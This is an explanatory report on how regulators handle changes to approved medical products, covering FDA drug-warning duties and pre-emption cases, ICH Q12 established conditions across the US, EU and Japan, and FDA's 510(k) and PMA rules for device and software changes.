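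Congress had also considered a Senate provision that would have required FDA to approve every label change in advance, but left it out. It stated instead that companies remained responsible for maintaining their labels under the existing rules, including the rule on CBE supplements. The new power therefore lets FDA act when a company doesn't want to warn, without delaying companies that do.

Section 505(o)(4) now also covers information about reduced effectiveness. *When the Label Lags the Science* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a cancer specialist petitioned FDA to use it on six immunotherapy drugs at once. The petition seeks to limit their use in lung cancer patients with either of two genetic changes, whose disease other drugs target directly. FDA already works with companies to update older cancer labels, but requiring label changes for six products together would be an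 unusual use of the power.

The power also left the courts with the difficult question of whether FDA has decided that no warning is justified when it knows about a risk and doesn't order one.

This rule was partly at issue in the Fosamax litigation. More than 500 patients who had broken a thigh bone between 1999 and 2010 sued Merck for not warning them. Merck had told FDA about the theoretical risk before the drug's approval in 1995, and reports of actual fractures followed. In 2008 Merck asked FDA for prior approval of two label changes. FDA agreed that the label could mention the fractures under adverse reactions, but it rejected the "stress fractures" wording proposed for the precautions section and invited Merck to try again. Merck withdrew the application, made the first change through a CBE supplement, and left the precautions section unchanged. It added a warning about these fractures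 to that part of the label only in 2011, after FDA ordered it to.

Merck argued that the refusal was clear evidence that FDA would have rejected any such warning. In *Albrecht*, the Supreme Court held that a company making this argument must show that it fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA told the company it would not approve one. A judge, not a jury, must decide whether the company has shown this. The Court left the lower courts to apply the test to Merck.

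Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but thought the majority had neglected section 505(o)(4). He reasoned that because FDA must act on new risks, its failure to require a warning implies that it found none justified. The government took the same view of FDA's conduct before October 2010. This inference is reasonable when FDA has studied a risk closely, as it did with Fosamax. It would be much weaker for a drug like Phenergan, where FDA had the information for years and apparently gave the question little thought.

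The trial judge again ruled for Merck, but the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed in 2024. According to the law firm Dechert, the appeals court required the record to be "abundantly clear" that the company could not have complied with both laws. The judges could not tell whether FDA had refused the 2008 wording because the evidence was too weak or because "stress fractures" misdescribed the risk. According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, they held that in such a close case they had to choose the reading that disfavored pre-emption. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025) reported. That left 1,046 cases pending, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption*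 (2025).

A company that asks FDA for permission to add a warning and receives an ambiguous refusal therefore still risks a lawsuit. It can reduce that risk by pressing FDA for a clear answer, or by adding the warning through a CBE-0 and leaving FDA to object.

In the most recent major ruling on warnings, *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sided seven to two with the maker of the weedkiller Roundup. Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, explains that a clause in the federal pesticide law expressly overrides state requirements and bars lawsuits over a missing cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency approved the label without one. Dechert (2026) expects the reasoning to extend to other products covered by similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs.

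Congress has written no such clause for prescription drugs. According to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims*, *Durnell* therefore does not directly change *Wyeth* or *Albrecht*, but companies may cite it by analogy where FDA has specifically considered and rejected a warning.

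## Which details of a drug application count as binding under ICH Q12?

FDA's reporting categories apply only to changes in the binding details of an approved application, and for years FDA and drug companies had no shared understanding of which details were binding. The regulation requires companies to notify FDA of a change to "each condition established in an approved application". An application may describe the mixing speed, the powder's moisture limit, how chemists developed the formula and the results of each test batch, and the regulation does not specify which of these are conditions.

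In its 2015 draft guidance *Established Conditions*, FDA acknowledged that there was no common understanding of the term. It was concerned that some companies were filing supplements for changes they could have handled internally, while others were failing to report important changes, which inspectors later found. The confusion could also discourage companies from improving their processes. According to FDAnews' *FDA Clarifies When to Report Postapproval CMC Changes*, an FDA spokesman said some companies were reluctant to include more manufacturing information in their applications because they feared the agency would treat every detail as binding.

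A company that sells a drug worldwide has to establish which details of its application are binding in each country. *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management*, from ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, gives the example of a laboratory that tests products containing 20 different active ingredients. The laboratory wants to replace its test methods with a single, more efficient one. The products are sold in 176 countries under 6,364 licences, and making the change everywhere would take ten years or more.

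The trade groups PhRMA and BIO, which represent drug and biotechnology companies, responded to FDA's draft by asking the agency to work more closely with the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) (Brennan, 2016, *PhRMA, BIO Call for Global Approach on Regulations Governing Manufacturing Changes*). ICH brings together drug regulators and industry bodies to write common technical guidelines, which each regulator then adopts under its own law. ICH had already endorsed a plan for a guideline on this subject, Q12, in September 2014. It published a draft in November 2017 and adopted the final version on 20 November 2019.

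### Binding conditions and supportive information

ICH Q12, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), defines established conditions as "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality". A company that changes one must make a filing. The rest of the manufacturing section is supportive information, which the company includes so that reviewers can understand how it developed the drug and makes it. The company can revise this information later without a filing.

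ICH lists where each kind of information usually belongs. The established conditions generally include:

- the formula and the batch recipe;
- the manufacturing and testing sites;
- the steps of the process and their order;
- the tests the drug must pass, with their limits;
- the packaging material, storage conditions and shelf life.

Supportive information, which does not bind the company, includes the drug's development history, validation studies, individual batch results and the reasons for choosing each limit. For example, the company is bound by a limit on an impurity but not by the batch results it used to justify that limit.

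"Binding" has a narrower meaning in ICH Q12 than in everyday speech. If a company promises to send the regulator more stability data after approval, ICH classes the promise as supportive information rather than as binding. The company must still keep the promise, but national rules on such commitments govern any change to it.

ICH does not want companies to respond by writing thinner applications, and it expects the description of the process to be as detailed as before. The distinction should make that easier, because a company that knows a detail is supportive has less reason to withhold it. (Anyone sorting revisions of an AI safety framework would also have to separate its commitments from its explanations.)

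The 2017 draft had a more complicated scheme. It distinguished "explicit" conditions, which the company proposed, from "implicit" ones, which followed from national rules, and it added a class of "key" process parameters alongside the critical ones. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH guideline Q12* (2019) records objections from companies and trade groups that these terms would cause new confusion. ICH dropped all three terms from the final guideline.

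### Categories, including no report at all

Once a company and a regulator agree that a detail is binding, they still need to settle how the company should report a change to it. ICH encourages regulators to sort changes by risk into requests for prior approval, notifications, and changes that the company only records internally. FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021), which contains ICH's worked examples, divides notifications into moderate and low risk and matches the categories to American and European filings. (The European Union calls a change to an authorized medicine a "variation".)

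| ICH category | FDA filing | EU filing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | PAS | Type II variation |
| Notification, moderate risk | CBE-30 | Type IB variation |
| Notification, low risk | CBE-0 or annual report | Type IA variation |
| Not reported | None | None |

Changes in the bottom row fall below all three general tiers. FDA eventually learns about a change listed in an annual report, but a company records an unreported change only in its own files, where an inspector may or may not see it.

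### How a company works out what is binding

The difficult cases are mostly process parameters, which are settings such as temperature, speed and time. ICH recommends that a company make two separate assessments of each parameter.

To decide whether a manufacturing parameter is binding, the company first assesses whether it could affect the drug's quality. The company considers how severe the harm would be and whether its experiments covered the full range of variation it expects in practice. A parameter is critical if varying it affects a property that the drug must have. Critical parameters become established conditions, which are binding, and so does any other parameter whose effect on quality the company cannot reasonably exclude. The company will usually have to treat a parameter it has never studied as binding.

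The company then assesses how risky it would be to change that condition, given all the other controls in the process, and this risk determines the reporting category. Even a very important parameter can get a lighter category if a later test would reliably catch a mistake.

The company proposes the list, and the regulator decides whether to approve it. FDA's *ICH Q12* (2021), a draft guidance on using the guideline in the United States, recommends that companies justify what they leave off the list as well as what they include. If a step has five parameters and the company lists three, it should explain why the other two don't belong.

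The number of binding details depends on how well the company understands its process. Under what ICH calls a minimal approach, the company knows little about how its settings and materials affect the drug, so it has to fix many of them. Under an enhanced approach, it has studied those relationships and can fix only the inputs that matter most. Both approaches are parameter-based, meaning that they mainly control the inputs to the process. Under a performance-based approach, which mainly controls the output, the company measures the product as it is being made and adjusts the settings to keep the result on target, so it can fix fewer of them in advance.

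### One mixing step, three lists

The annex applies the three approaches to a step in which a factory mixes an active ingredient with three inactive ones before making tablets. The numbers are invented, and FDA warns companies not to use the example as a template. The table shows the main entries, with the FDA filings that correspond to ICH's categories.

| Detail | Minimal approach | Enhanced approach | Performance-based approach |
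|---|---|---|---|
| Particle size of the active ingredient | 20–50 µm; PAS to widen | 5–200 µm; CBE-30 to widen | 5–200 µm; CBE-30 to widen |
| Moisture in the active ingredient | Below 1.0%; CBE-30 | Not binding | Not binding |
| Operating principle (tumbling) | PAS | PAS | PAS |
| Type of mixer (V-blender) | CBE-30 | CBE-0 or annual report | Not binding |
| Mixing speed | 20 rpm; CBE-30 | 10–20 rpm; CBE-30 | Not binding |
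| Mixing time | 20 minutes; CBE-30 | 15–25 minutes; CBE-30 | Not binding |
| Method of testing that the powder is evenly mixed | Laboratory test; CBE-30 | No test at this step | Online analyzer; PAS |

A detail such as moisture can stop being binding if a company shows that it does not affect the product. Damp powder may flow badly, which could leave some tablets with more of the drug than others. The minimal company has not studied this in detail, so its moisture limit is binding. Changing the limit is only a moderate risk, because a powered feeder in the tablet press makes uneven tablets less likely. The enhanced company has tested a range of moisture levels and found no effect on how the powder flows or how much drug each tablet contains, so it can treat moisture as supportive information.

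Particle size stays on the list but moves to a lower category. The minimal company has no data outside 20–50 µm, and particles of another size might mix or dissolve differently, so it needs prior approval to widen the range. The enhanced company has tested particles from 5 to 200 µm. It found that size did not affect how the drug dissolved and that the powder still mixed well enough, so it can go beyond that range with a CBE-30. Under every approach, tightening the range requires a low-risk notification.

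For speed and time, the category stays the same, but the company has more freedom to adjust them. To slow its mixer from 20 to 15 rpm, the minimal company must file a CBE-30 first. The enhanced company can make the same change without a filing, because 15 rpm is within its approved range. The performance-based company doesn't need a fixed speed. It uses a near-infrared analyzer to measure how evenly the powder is mixed, and adjusts the speed and time accordingly.

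The full example has ten entries, including three that the table above leaves out: the mixing scale, the standards for the inactive ingredients and the limit on unevenness. All ten are binding under the minimal approach, seven under the enhanced approach and six under the performance-based approach. But a company using the performance-based approach needs prior approval to change the measuring principle of its analyzer, whereas a company using the minimal approach can change its laboratory test with a CBE-30. The performance-based approach relies on that one instrument to show that the powder is properly mixed, so changing it is one of the riskiest changes the company can make.

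More research does not always put a change in a lighter reporting category. In another of the annex's examples, a company grows cells that produce an antibody. Under the minimal approach, it needs prior approval to change either the temperature or an unnamed "input Y", because it has studied neither. Under the enhanced approach, experiments show that temperature has a low-to-moderate effect on an important property of the antibody, so the company can change it with a CBE-30. They also show that input Y has a large effect, so changing it still needs prior approval. Changing the limit on microbes in the culture needs prior approval under all three approaches, because contamination at that stage would be very serious.

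### The lifecycle document

A company that proposes its own established conditions lists them in a product lifecycle management document, with the reporting category for each. The document also lists any work the company has promised to do after approval and any protocols it has agreed with the regulator for future changes. FDA recommends a table that gives, for each condition, the page of the application where it is justified and the factory where it applies. If the company leaves a reporting category blank, the ordinary regulations and guidance apply.

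FDA's sample document uses the mixing step from the company that took the enhanced approach. If the company replaces its V-blender with any mixer that has the same operating principle, it reports the change in its annual report. Under FDA's older equipment guidance, a factory that replaced a V-blender with a bin tumbler had to choose the filing category itself. With this document, the company and FDA agree on the category before the mixer needs replacing.

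Companies in the United States can choose whether to propose conditions. If a company proposes none, FDA uses the conditions that its regulations and guidance already imply. A company can also propose conditions for a single step, such as mixing, and leave the rest of the process under the ordinary rules.

FDA is stricter about changes to the list of established conditions. A company can add a condition that gives more assurance of quality with a changes-being-effected supplement (CBE-0), if it accepts the usual reporting category for that condition. A supplement that removes a condition or lowers its reporting category must be a prior approval supplement (PAS). Otherwise a company could take a detail off the list without permission and then change it without telling FDA.

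### Why the company needs a good quality system

When a company doesn't have to report a change, its pharmaceutical quality system, the procedures and staff it uses to manage quality, is the main protection for patients. ICH makes an effective system a condition of using Q12. For each change, whether or not a regulator will see it, the company should assess the risk and decide in advance what data it needs and what results would be acceptable. The right people must then approve or reject the change, and afterwards someone must check that it worked and had no unintended effects. Managers should also track how often the quality unit rejects proposals.

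FDA relies on routine inspections, by itself or by foreign regulators it considers capable, and on other information it has. It does not conduct a special inspection before letting a company use these tools. It also asks companies to include in each annual report a copy of any laboratory method they have changed without a filing. FDA typically doesn't review these copies, but it can use them to discover that a supposedly minor revision altered a binding condition.

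FDA can withdraw this flexibility. If inspectors find serious problems with how a company manages changes, FDA may revise the approved conditions or categories until the company fixes the problems. The flexibility also doesn't automatically extend to a new factory. A company that wants to keep its list there has to reassess the relevant conditions, and FDA considers whether the site deserves the same treatment. Between inspections, companies largely judge their own work, so one with a weak quality system could make many bad changes before FDA noticed.

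### Does Q12 favor companies with more data?

In the mixing example, the company using the enhanced approach gets its shorter list by running experiments, which cost money. Kinapse, a consultancy, pointed out in the 2019 comments that older products would need more development studies before their makers could propose conditions. The drug company Janssen warned that applying the new concepts to existing products could be labor-intensive. A company that sells an old generic at a low price may never recover the cost of such studies, so large companies with new and profitable drugs could benefit most.

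The main reply is that regulators have less reason to check a change in advance when the company already understands the change's effects. The lighter category rewards reducing uncertainty, and input Y did not get one because the research confirmed the danger. A company that does no extra research is no worse off than before, since it can continue under the existing rules. A company that does want to do the research can start with one manufacturing step, and ICH accepts knowledge from years of commercial production as well as from new experiments.

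ICH also included a simpler route for products without an agreed list. For certain frequent changes, a company that follows a standard procedure and meets all its criteria can make the change first and notify the regulator immediately afterward or later. So far, ICH has written such a procedure only for changes to laboratory test methods, and not every regulator has to accept it.

These replies deal with safety better than with competition. If two companies make equally good tablets, the one that could afford the experiments can replace its mixer with less paperwork. But a regulator could remove that advantage only by making the better-informed company file more, or by giving the same freedom to a company that doesn't know how a different mixer would affect its tablets.

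### Where Q12 stands in 2026

FDA issued Q12 as final guidance in May 2021. Eglovitch (2021) reported in *FDA issues ICH Q12 guidance and others on clinical trials, safety testing* that the agency expected it to free up attention for higher-risk changes. FDA published its draft guidance on implementation the same month, drawing on a 2019 pilot program, according to RAPS. More than five years later, FDA still labels that document a draft and "Not for implementation". FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the guidances issued between January and 20 October 2026. American companies can therefore propose established conditions under the final guideline, but FDA's detailed advice on how to do so is still provisional.

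When the European Union adopted Q12, parts of the guideline were incompatible with EU law, which left its practical implementation uncertain, according to Citeline's *EU Sees Snags In Implementing ICH Guide On Post-Approval Changes*. The EU has since amended its regulation on variations, with effect from January 2025. New guidelines under that regulation, which have applied since 15 January 2026, recognize the lifecycle document for the first time, according to EMA's *New Variations Guidelines webinar for MAH (human)* (2026).

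So far, the PLCM document gives companies in the EU little flexibility. According to EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document* (2026), it is optional, and a company can introduce it only through a Type II variation, the most demanding kind. Companies can use it even if they developed their product under a minimal approach. But they must report each later change according to the EU's standard classification, whatever category the document gives. A change to a binding element needs a variation even if the document doesn't mention that element. EMA doesn't consider the document necessary for managing medicines in the EU, and supports it mainly because a common format may help companies that sell in several regions.

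The EU has instead lowered the category of some changes for all companies. Under the new guidelines, a major change to the manufacturing process for a biological medicine is still a Type II variation, but other process changes are no longer Type II by default. Adding a site that performs biological tests on an active substance has moved from Type II to Type IB. Companies can use the lower categories without negotiating a list of their own, but they must still meet the conditions for each category. EMA expects a second revision after the EU finishes rewriting its basic pharmaceutical laws.

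Japan adopted ICH Q12 in October 2021 and requires companies to describe binding process parameters in the application. For each parameter, the company states whether a change needs approval or only a minor change notification. *Considerations for Pre-specifying the Change Categories for Manufacturing Process Parameters* (2026), a notice on chemical drugs from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), explains how to choose between the two. The choice depends largely on how close the parameter is to the point where the product would fail.

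Suppose a powder mixes properly only if it is mixed for 10 to 30 minutes. If the company writes "10 to 30 minutes" in its application, it will need approval to change that range, because any extension could spoil the product. If it writes "18 to 22 minutes", it may be able to change the range with a notification. It would have to show, preferably with data from its own equipment, that the actual mixing time stays well away from 10 and 30 minutes. The narrower range gives the factory less day-to-day flexibility but is easier to change. If a failure could leave a drug unsterile or contaminated with a virus, PMDA considers approval appropriate even when the margin is wide.

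Japan doesn't yet have a category between full approval and minor notification, but a law passed in May 2025 will create one. Baker McKenzie's *Japan* explains that companies will be able to get moderate-risk changes approved in about 40 days and report minor manufacturing changes once a year. These provisions must take effect by 14 May 2028, and PMDA said in March 2026 that they were still under discussion. Canada is also introducing Q12 in stages. According to Health Canada's *Implementation of ICH Q12*, the first stage, planned for December 2025, leaves out established conditions.

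## When does a change to a medical device need a new FDA submission?

The answer depends on how the device reached the market. If FDA cleared it through a 510(k), the manufacturer decides whether a change requires a new one. If it decides that no new 510(k) is needed, it records its reasons in its own files and usually doesn't notify FDA. If the device has premarket approval (PMA), the manufacturer must make a filing with FDA for every change that affects safety or effectiveness. The types of filing are much like the categories for drug changes.

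### The legal test for 510(k) devices

*When a premarket notification submission is required* (title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 807.81(a)(3)) covers significant changes to the design, components, method of manufacture or intended use of a device that a company already sells. The company must submit a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in its material, energy source or manufacturing process, or for a "major change or modification in the intended use". It must file at least 90 days before it starts distributing the changed device. It also has to wait until FDA clears the change.

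Because of the word "could", a company must file if a significant effect, good or bad, is possible, even if it doesn't expect one. The words "significantly" and "major" are harder to apply, and FDA acknowledges that its staff and manufacturers sometimes interpret them differently.

A company that decides against a new 510(k) writes what the industry calls a letter to file and FDA's guidance calls documentation. FDA recommends a signed record that describes the change and the reason for it, compares the modified device with the version FDA last cleared, and explains why the company thinks it doesn't need a new 510(k). Ticking "yes" or "no" beside each question in FDA's guidance isn't enough, because an FDA investigator must be able to follow the reasoning later.

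FDA doesn't receive the letter, although its investigators can ask to see it during an inspection. The agency may also learn about the change from the company's next 510(k), which should mention earlier changes to anything that the first 510(k) described. That would include a reworded warning but not a new resistor on a circuit board. If the company never needs another 510(k) and no investigator asks, FDA may never learn of the change.

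The company must still control the change internally. FDA's quality system rules require it to review and approve each design change, check that the changed device meets its specifications, and keep records. Since February 2026 these rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, whose requirements FDA considers substantially similar to the old ones. For many changes, FDA considers this internal control enough to assure safety and effectiveness, much as ICH Q12 relies on a drug company's quality system for changes the company does not have to report.

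### FDA's questions for the manufacturer

FDA's general guidance of October 2017 gives manufacturers a series of flowcharts. The company first asks whether it is making the change to significantly improve safety or effectiveness, for example in response to injuries. If so, it probably needs a new 510(k) and can skip the other questions. Otherwise, it works through separate branches for labeling, for technology and performance, and for materials. Diagnostic tests that analyze samples such as blood have their own branch in place of the last two. Manufacturing changes have no branch, so the company considers whether a new process alters the label, performance or materials.

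| Branch | Probably needs a new 510(k) | Probably needs only a letter to file |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Relabeling a single-use device as reusable | Relabeling a reusable device as single-use |
| Labeling | Selling a prescription device over the counter | Restricting an over-the-counter device to prescription |
| Technology | Adding a bile-duct stent 2 mm wider than any in the cleared range | Adding a stent within the cleared range |
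| Materials | Making a catheter from a plastic that only a competitor has used | Using a plastic from the company's own cleared catheter, processed in the same way for the same kind of use |

In the labeling branch, the company looks mainly at who will use the device, on whom and for what. Adding a disease or a new group of patients usually requires a 510(k), while dropping one of three cleared uses usually doesn't. A company can change the intended patients without rewriting the stated use. In FDA's example, the instructions change from using the device when symptoms appear to using it every day, so it now also treats healthy people.

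In the technology branch, almost any change to how a device works, what controls it or what kind of energy it uses requires a new 510(k). A switch from mains power to an internal battery is one example. For smaller design changes, the decision depends on the importance of the altered part as well as the size of the change. A 1 mm change in the diameter of an endoscope's working channel, through which doctors pass instruments, is more likely to matter than a 1 mm change in the endoscope's length. The extra stent in the table doesn't need a new 510(k) because the company had already shown that the narrowest and widest stents were the riskiest, so a size in between should be no riskier.

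In the materials branch, the company first considers whether the new material touches the patient, directly or through a fluid. If it does and raises a new concern about how the body will react, the company can still avoid a 510(k) by pointing to one of its own cleared or approved devices that uses the same material, processed the same way, with contact at least as long and as risky. A competitor's device usually doesn't qualify, because the company can't know exactly how it was made. If the new material might also affect performance, such as the device's strength, the company goes back to the technology branch.

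FDA treats device labeling changes partly as it treats drug warnings. A manufacturer can usually add a warning with only a letter to file, which is even easier than a drug company's CBE-0. But a company that deletes a known limitation from the label of a blood test, without fixing the test, probably needs a 510(k). If there is a pressing public health need, a manufacturer can add a contraindication immediately and send FDA a 510(k) marked "change being effected", but it must normally wait for clearance before it removes one.

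Manufacturers don't get this head start for design improvements. If a manufacturer thickens the wire in a stent so that it breaks less often, FDA expects a new 510(k), because the thickness is critical to how the stent performs. A change meant to prevent one failure could cause another, so intending to improve the device doesn't exempt the change from review. As a result, patients may keep receiving the weaker stent while FDA reviews the stronger one.

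### Risk assessment and testing

If the specific questions don't determine whether a change needs a new 510(k), the company assesses how likely the change is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. The change probably needs a 510(k) if it creates an unacceptable new risk or significantly alters an existing one. The assessment excludes risks that are both unlikely and minor, and hypothetical risks with no scientific support.

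The company has to judge the risk of a change before it takes its own safeguards into account. FDA gives the example of a device that heats fluid. Customers complain that it is slow, so the manufacturer installs a more powerful heater, which could make the fluid hot enough to cause a more serious burn. The risk moves from "tolerable but undesirable" to "unacceptable". The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) even if it adds a control that brings the risk back down. Otherwise a company could create a serious hazard, decide for itself that its safeguard worked, and never show either to FDA.

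A change can require a new submission solely because it might make the device less effective. In another example, the maker of a device for mild wrinkles around the eyes wants to promote it for severe wrinkles on the upper chest. The company finds no additional danger, but the device may work much less well on different skin, so FDA expects a 510(k).

The company tests the change after this assessment. If it has concluded that the change could significantly affect safety, it must file even if the tests succeed. If it has concluded that a 510(k) is unnecessary, it must confirm this with the same kinds of tests it used for the original design, and reconsider if the results are unexpected. For example, a company that lengthens its urinary catheter by a few millimeters predicts no new risk and finds none in testing, so it writes a letter to file. A company that puts a more sensitive circuit in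 its monitoring device also predicts no new risk, but it gets unexpected results in a simulator, so it has to reconsider.

A company probably also needs a 510(k) if it can validate the new design only with clinical data, or if the design passes only under a new test or a different pass mark. Without the rule about tests and pass marks, a company could make almost any change look harmless by choosing an easier test. A company can still update its tests to keep up with scientific advances.

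### Small changes that add up

A manufacturer must compare each new version with the version that FDA most recently cleared, not with the one it sold last month. Suppose a company lengthens a tube by 3 mm a year for four years. Each change may be trivial, but in the fourth year the company has to assess a tube that is 12 mm longer than the cleared one. Once the combined effect reaches the legal threshold, it should file a new 510(k). FDA used the same method in its tablet guidance, where a company measures each ingredient change from the approved target formula. (Anyone sorting revisions of an AI safety framework would also have to choose which earlier version to compare them with.)

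The rule works only if the company keeps good records. A device that FDA cleared ten years ago may have dozens of letters to file, written by employees who have since left. The person who assesses the next change has to work out the combined effect of all the earlier ones.

When a company makes several changes at once, it assesses each one separately and then all of them together. If only one requires a 510(k), the company can introduce the others immediately, as long as they don't depend on it.

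### Four changes to one heart monitor

On the same day in October 2017, FDA issued a companion guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*, which applies the same legal test to software. A metal part may break in one device out of a thousand, but a programming error is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. The guidance therefore recommends that manufacturers judge a software risk by its severity alone if they can't estimate its probability.

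The software chart has four questions:

1. Is the company making the change only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it can write a letter to file.
2. Is it only returning the device to the specification that FDA last cleared? If so, a letter to file is again enough.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? Or does it involve a new or modified safeguard against such harm? Either one probably requires a 510(k).
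4. Could the change significantly affect how the device performs its medical function? If so, it probably requires a 510(k).

Significant harm means an injury that needs professional medical treatment, permanent impairment or death.

Suppose a company sells a bedside monitor for intensive care units, which sounds an alarm when it detects a life-threatening heart rhythm. The company plans four changes, modeled on FDA's examples for various devices.

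| Change to the monitor | Question that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a security hole, with no other effect | 1 | Letter to file |
| Stop the software from cutting off patient ID numbers, as the cleared specification already required | 2 | Letter to file |
| Add an alarm for a loose electrode, which the monitor could mistake for a normal rhythm | 3 | New 510(k) |
| Alter the algorithm that detects dangerous rhythms | 4 | New 510(k) |

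The security patch is a simple case if the company has checked that it affects nothing else. If the patch also slowed the alarm, the company would have to continue to the later questions.

The second change corrects a fault that could attach laboratory results to the wrong patient. In FDA's example, a laboratory system mishandles the percent sign and reads the barcode "12345%678" as "12345". The manufacturer can still fix the fault without a new 510(k), because the cleared device's specification already covered invalid characters and the software had failed to follow it.

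The exemption depends on what the specification said. FDA describes two analyzers that both overwrite records incorrectly. In one, a programmer made a coding mistake, so the repair returns the device to its specification. In the other, the written requirement was wrong, and the manufacturer has to change the specification by adding a new database. The second manufacturer therefore has to continue past question 2.

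The loose-electrode alarm makes the monitor safer, but it needs a 510(k) because it guards against a serious harm that the cleared monitor didn't control. A badly designed alarm might fail to sound, or sound so often that nurses ignore it. FDA reached the same conclusion for an infusion pump whose maker split one blockage alarm into two so that staff could tell where the blockage was. If the cleared monitor had already dealt with loose electrodes effectively, a redundant alarm would probably have needed only a letter to file.

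FDA also distinguishes between changing a safeguard's limit and measuring more accurately whether a device has reached it. It gives two examples of a surgical robot that stops when its sensors give conflicting positions for an instrument. In both, the robot stops too often during normal surgery. One manufacturer allows the tip of the instrument to move further before the robot stops. This change needs a 510(k), even though the manufacturer's own analysis shows that the new limit is safe. The other manufacturer keeps the limit and reduces false alarms by improving the calculation, which doesn't require a 510(k) under question 3.

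The fourth change affects the monitor's main medical purpose, since a new algorithm might detect more dangerous rhythms but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. A change that only made the monitor more convenient would not require a 510(k) under Question 4. For example, making a laboratory analyzer 5% faster by moving samples more quickly before the analysis does not require a 510(k), but making it 20% faster by giving samples less time to react does, because the results may become less accurate.

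Even if the answer to all four questions is no, the company should consider how much code it has rewritten. Completely rewriting a core algorithm may have indirect effects, so it may require a 510(k) even if the company claims the same performance. Tidying up the code within the existing specification usually doesn't require one.

If the first two changes work independently of the others, the monitor's manufacturer could release them immediately and describe them in the 510(k) for the alarm and the algorithm. For some software changes, it could instead agree with FDA in advance on a predetermined change control plan.

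### The draft that Congress ordered FDA to withdraw

FDA first published guidance on the "could significantly affect" test in January 1997 and issued a draft replacement in 2011. The draft was highly controversial, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014). Manufacturers feared that they would have to submit many more 510(k)s with little benefit to patients.

Congress sided with the manufacturers. RAPS reported that legislators were receptive to the criticism partly because they already had concerns about other alleged problems with device regulation. A July 2012 law required FDA to withdraw the draft and barred the agency from issuing a replacement until it had reported to Congress on its plans. The 1997 guidance stayed in effect in the meantime.

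The manufacturers' main argument was that the old system worked. Medtech Insight's *Industry Says Update To 510(k) Modification Policy Should Emphasize Design Controls* (2013) reported that industry representatives saw no need for major changes. They wanted FDA to give more weight to design controls and risk management, the internal procedures that companies must follow whether or not they file. Predictability mattered too. A lawyer at Epstein Becker & Green said that companies had felt for a couple of decades that they reasonably understood what FDA expected, and that the withdrawal had left them "to grope in the dark". (That was an exaggeration, since FDA had gone back to using the 1997 guidance.)

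There was also a case for a stricter text, because the regulation's key words are vague and the company that interprets them saves time and money by deciding that a change isn't significant. Good internal procedures reduce that problem, but the same company runs them. FDA acknowledged that patient and consumer groups had generally supported going further than the industry wanted.

Congress had set a deadline of 9 January 2014 for the report, which came out on 25 February, according to IMDRF (2014), a forum of device regulators. FDA largely accepted the industry's position. It called the 1997 guidance a "solid foundation" that should stay mostly unchanged, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Listens To Industry Feedback On 510(k) Modifications Guidance Revisions*. Instrument Business Outlook reported that FDA also promised clearer definitions, more examples and advice on how to document a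 decision not to file.

FDA published new drafts in August 2016 and the two final guidances in October 2017. They keep the basic format of the 1997 text, and FDA said it did not intend to change its policy significantly. The added examples make common changes easier to classify. But neither Congress nor FDA changed the legal test or who applies it, so whether an unusual change needs a new submission still depends on whether the manufacturer considers it significant.

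### The ladder for PMA devices

By contrast, section 814.39 requires the maker of a PMA device, such as an implanted heart pump, to get FDA's approval before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless the change qualifies for a lighter filing. The word "significantly" does not appear in that test. FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes the filing options, which the table lists roughly from most to least demanding.

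| Filing | Typical change | When the company may make the change |
|---|---|---|
| New PMA | A redesign that calls for both new laboratory tests and new clinical studies | After approval |
| Panel-track supplement | A new use, or a significant design change, that needs substantial clinical data | After approval, possibly with advice from an outside panel |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change in materials, components, software or labeling, usually with new laboratory tests only | After approval |
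| Real-time supplement | A minor change in design, software, sterilization or labeling | After approval, based on a joint review at a meeting or similar forum |
| 30-day notice | A change in manufacturing method that affects safety or effectiveness | 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA objects |
| Special supplement | A stronger warning or an extra quality check | Once FDA acknowledges that the change qualifies |
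| Periodic report | A change that doesn't affect safety or effectiveness | Immediately |

The first four filings belong to the prior approval tier, the 30-day notice and the special supplement to the notify-first tier, and the periodic report to the report-later tier.

Which prior approval filing a company uses depends mainly on what new data it needs to show that the changed device is safe and effective. In its guidance on choosing a filing, FDA describes a heart pump that kept patients alive for weeks or months while they waited for a transplant. The company wanted to offer the same pump for permanent use in people who could not have a transplant. These patients were often older or had other illnesses, and they would depend on the pump for years, so the company had to run new clinical studies and repeat its reliability test under the new conditions. The company could still rely on most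 of its original laboratory work, so FDA considered a panel-track supplement appropriate.

A company may need a new premarket approval (PMA) for a modified device if it can't reuse enough of its old evidence. For example, one manufacturer added a steroid to the tip of a pacemaker wire to reduce inflammation, which also made the battery last longer. The pacemaker's purpose stayed the same, but FDA required a new PMA because the company needed new laboratory, animal and clinical data.

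Real-time supplements are for changes too small to need a long written review. FDA's examples include a different storage temperature and a minor modification to correct battery failures. The company has to request a joint review with FDA, and FDA has to agree to it.

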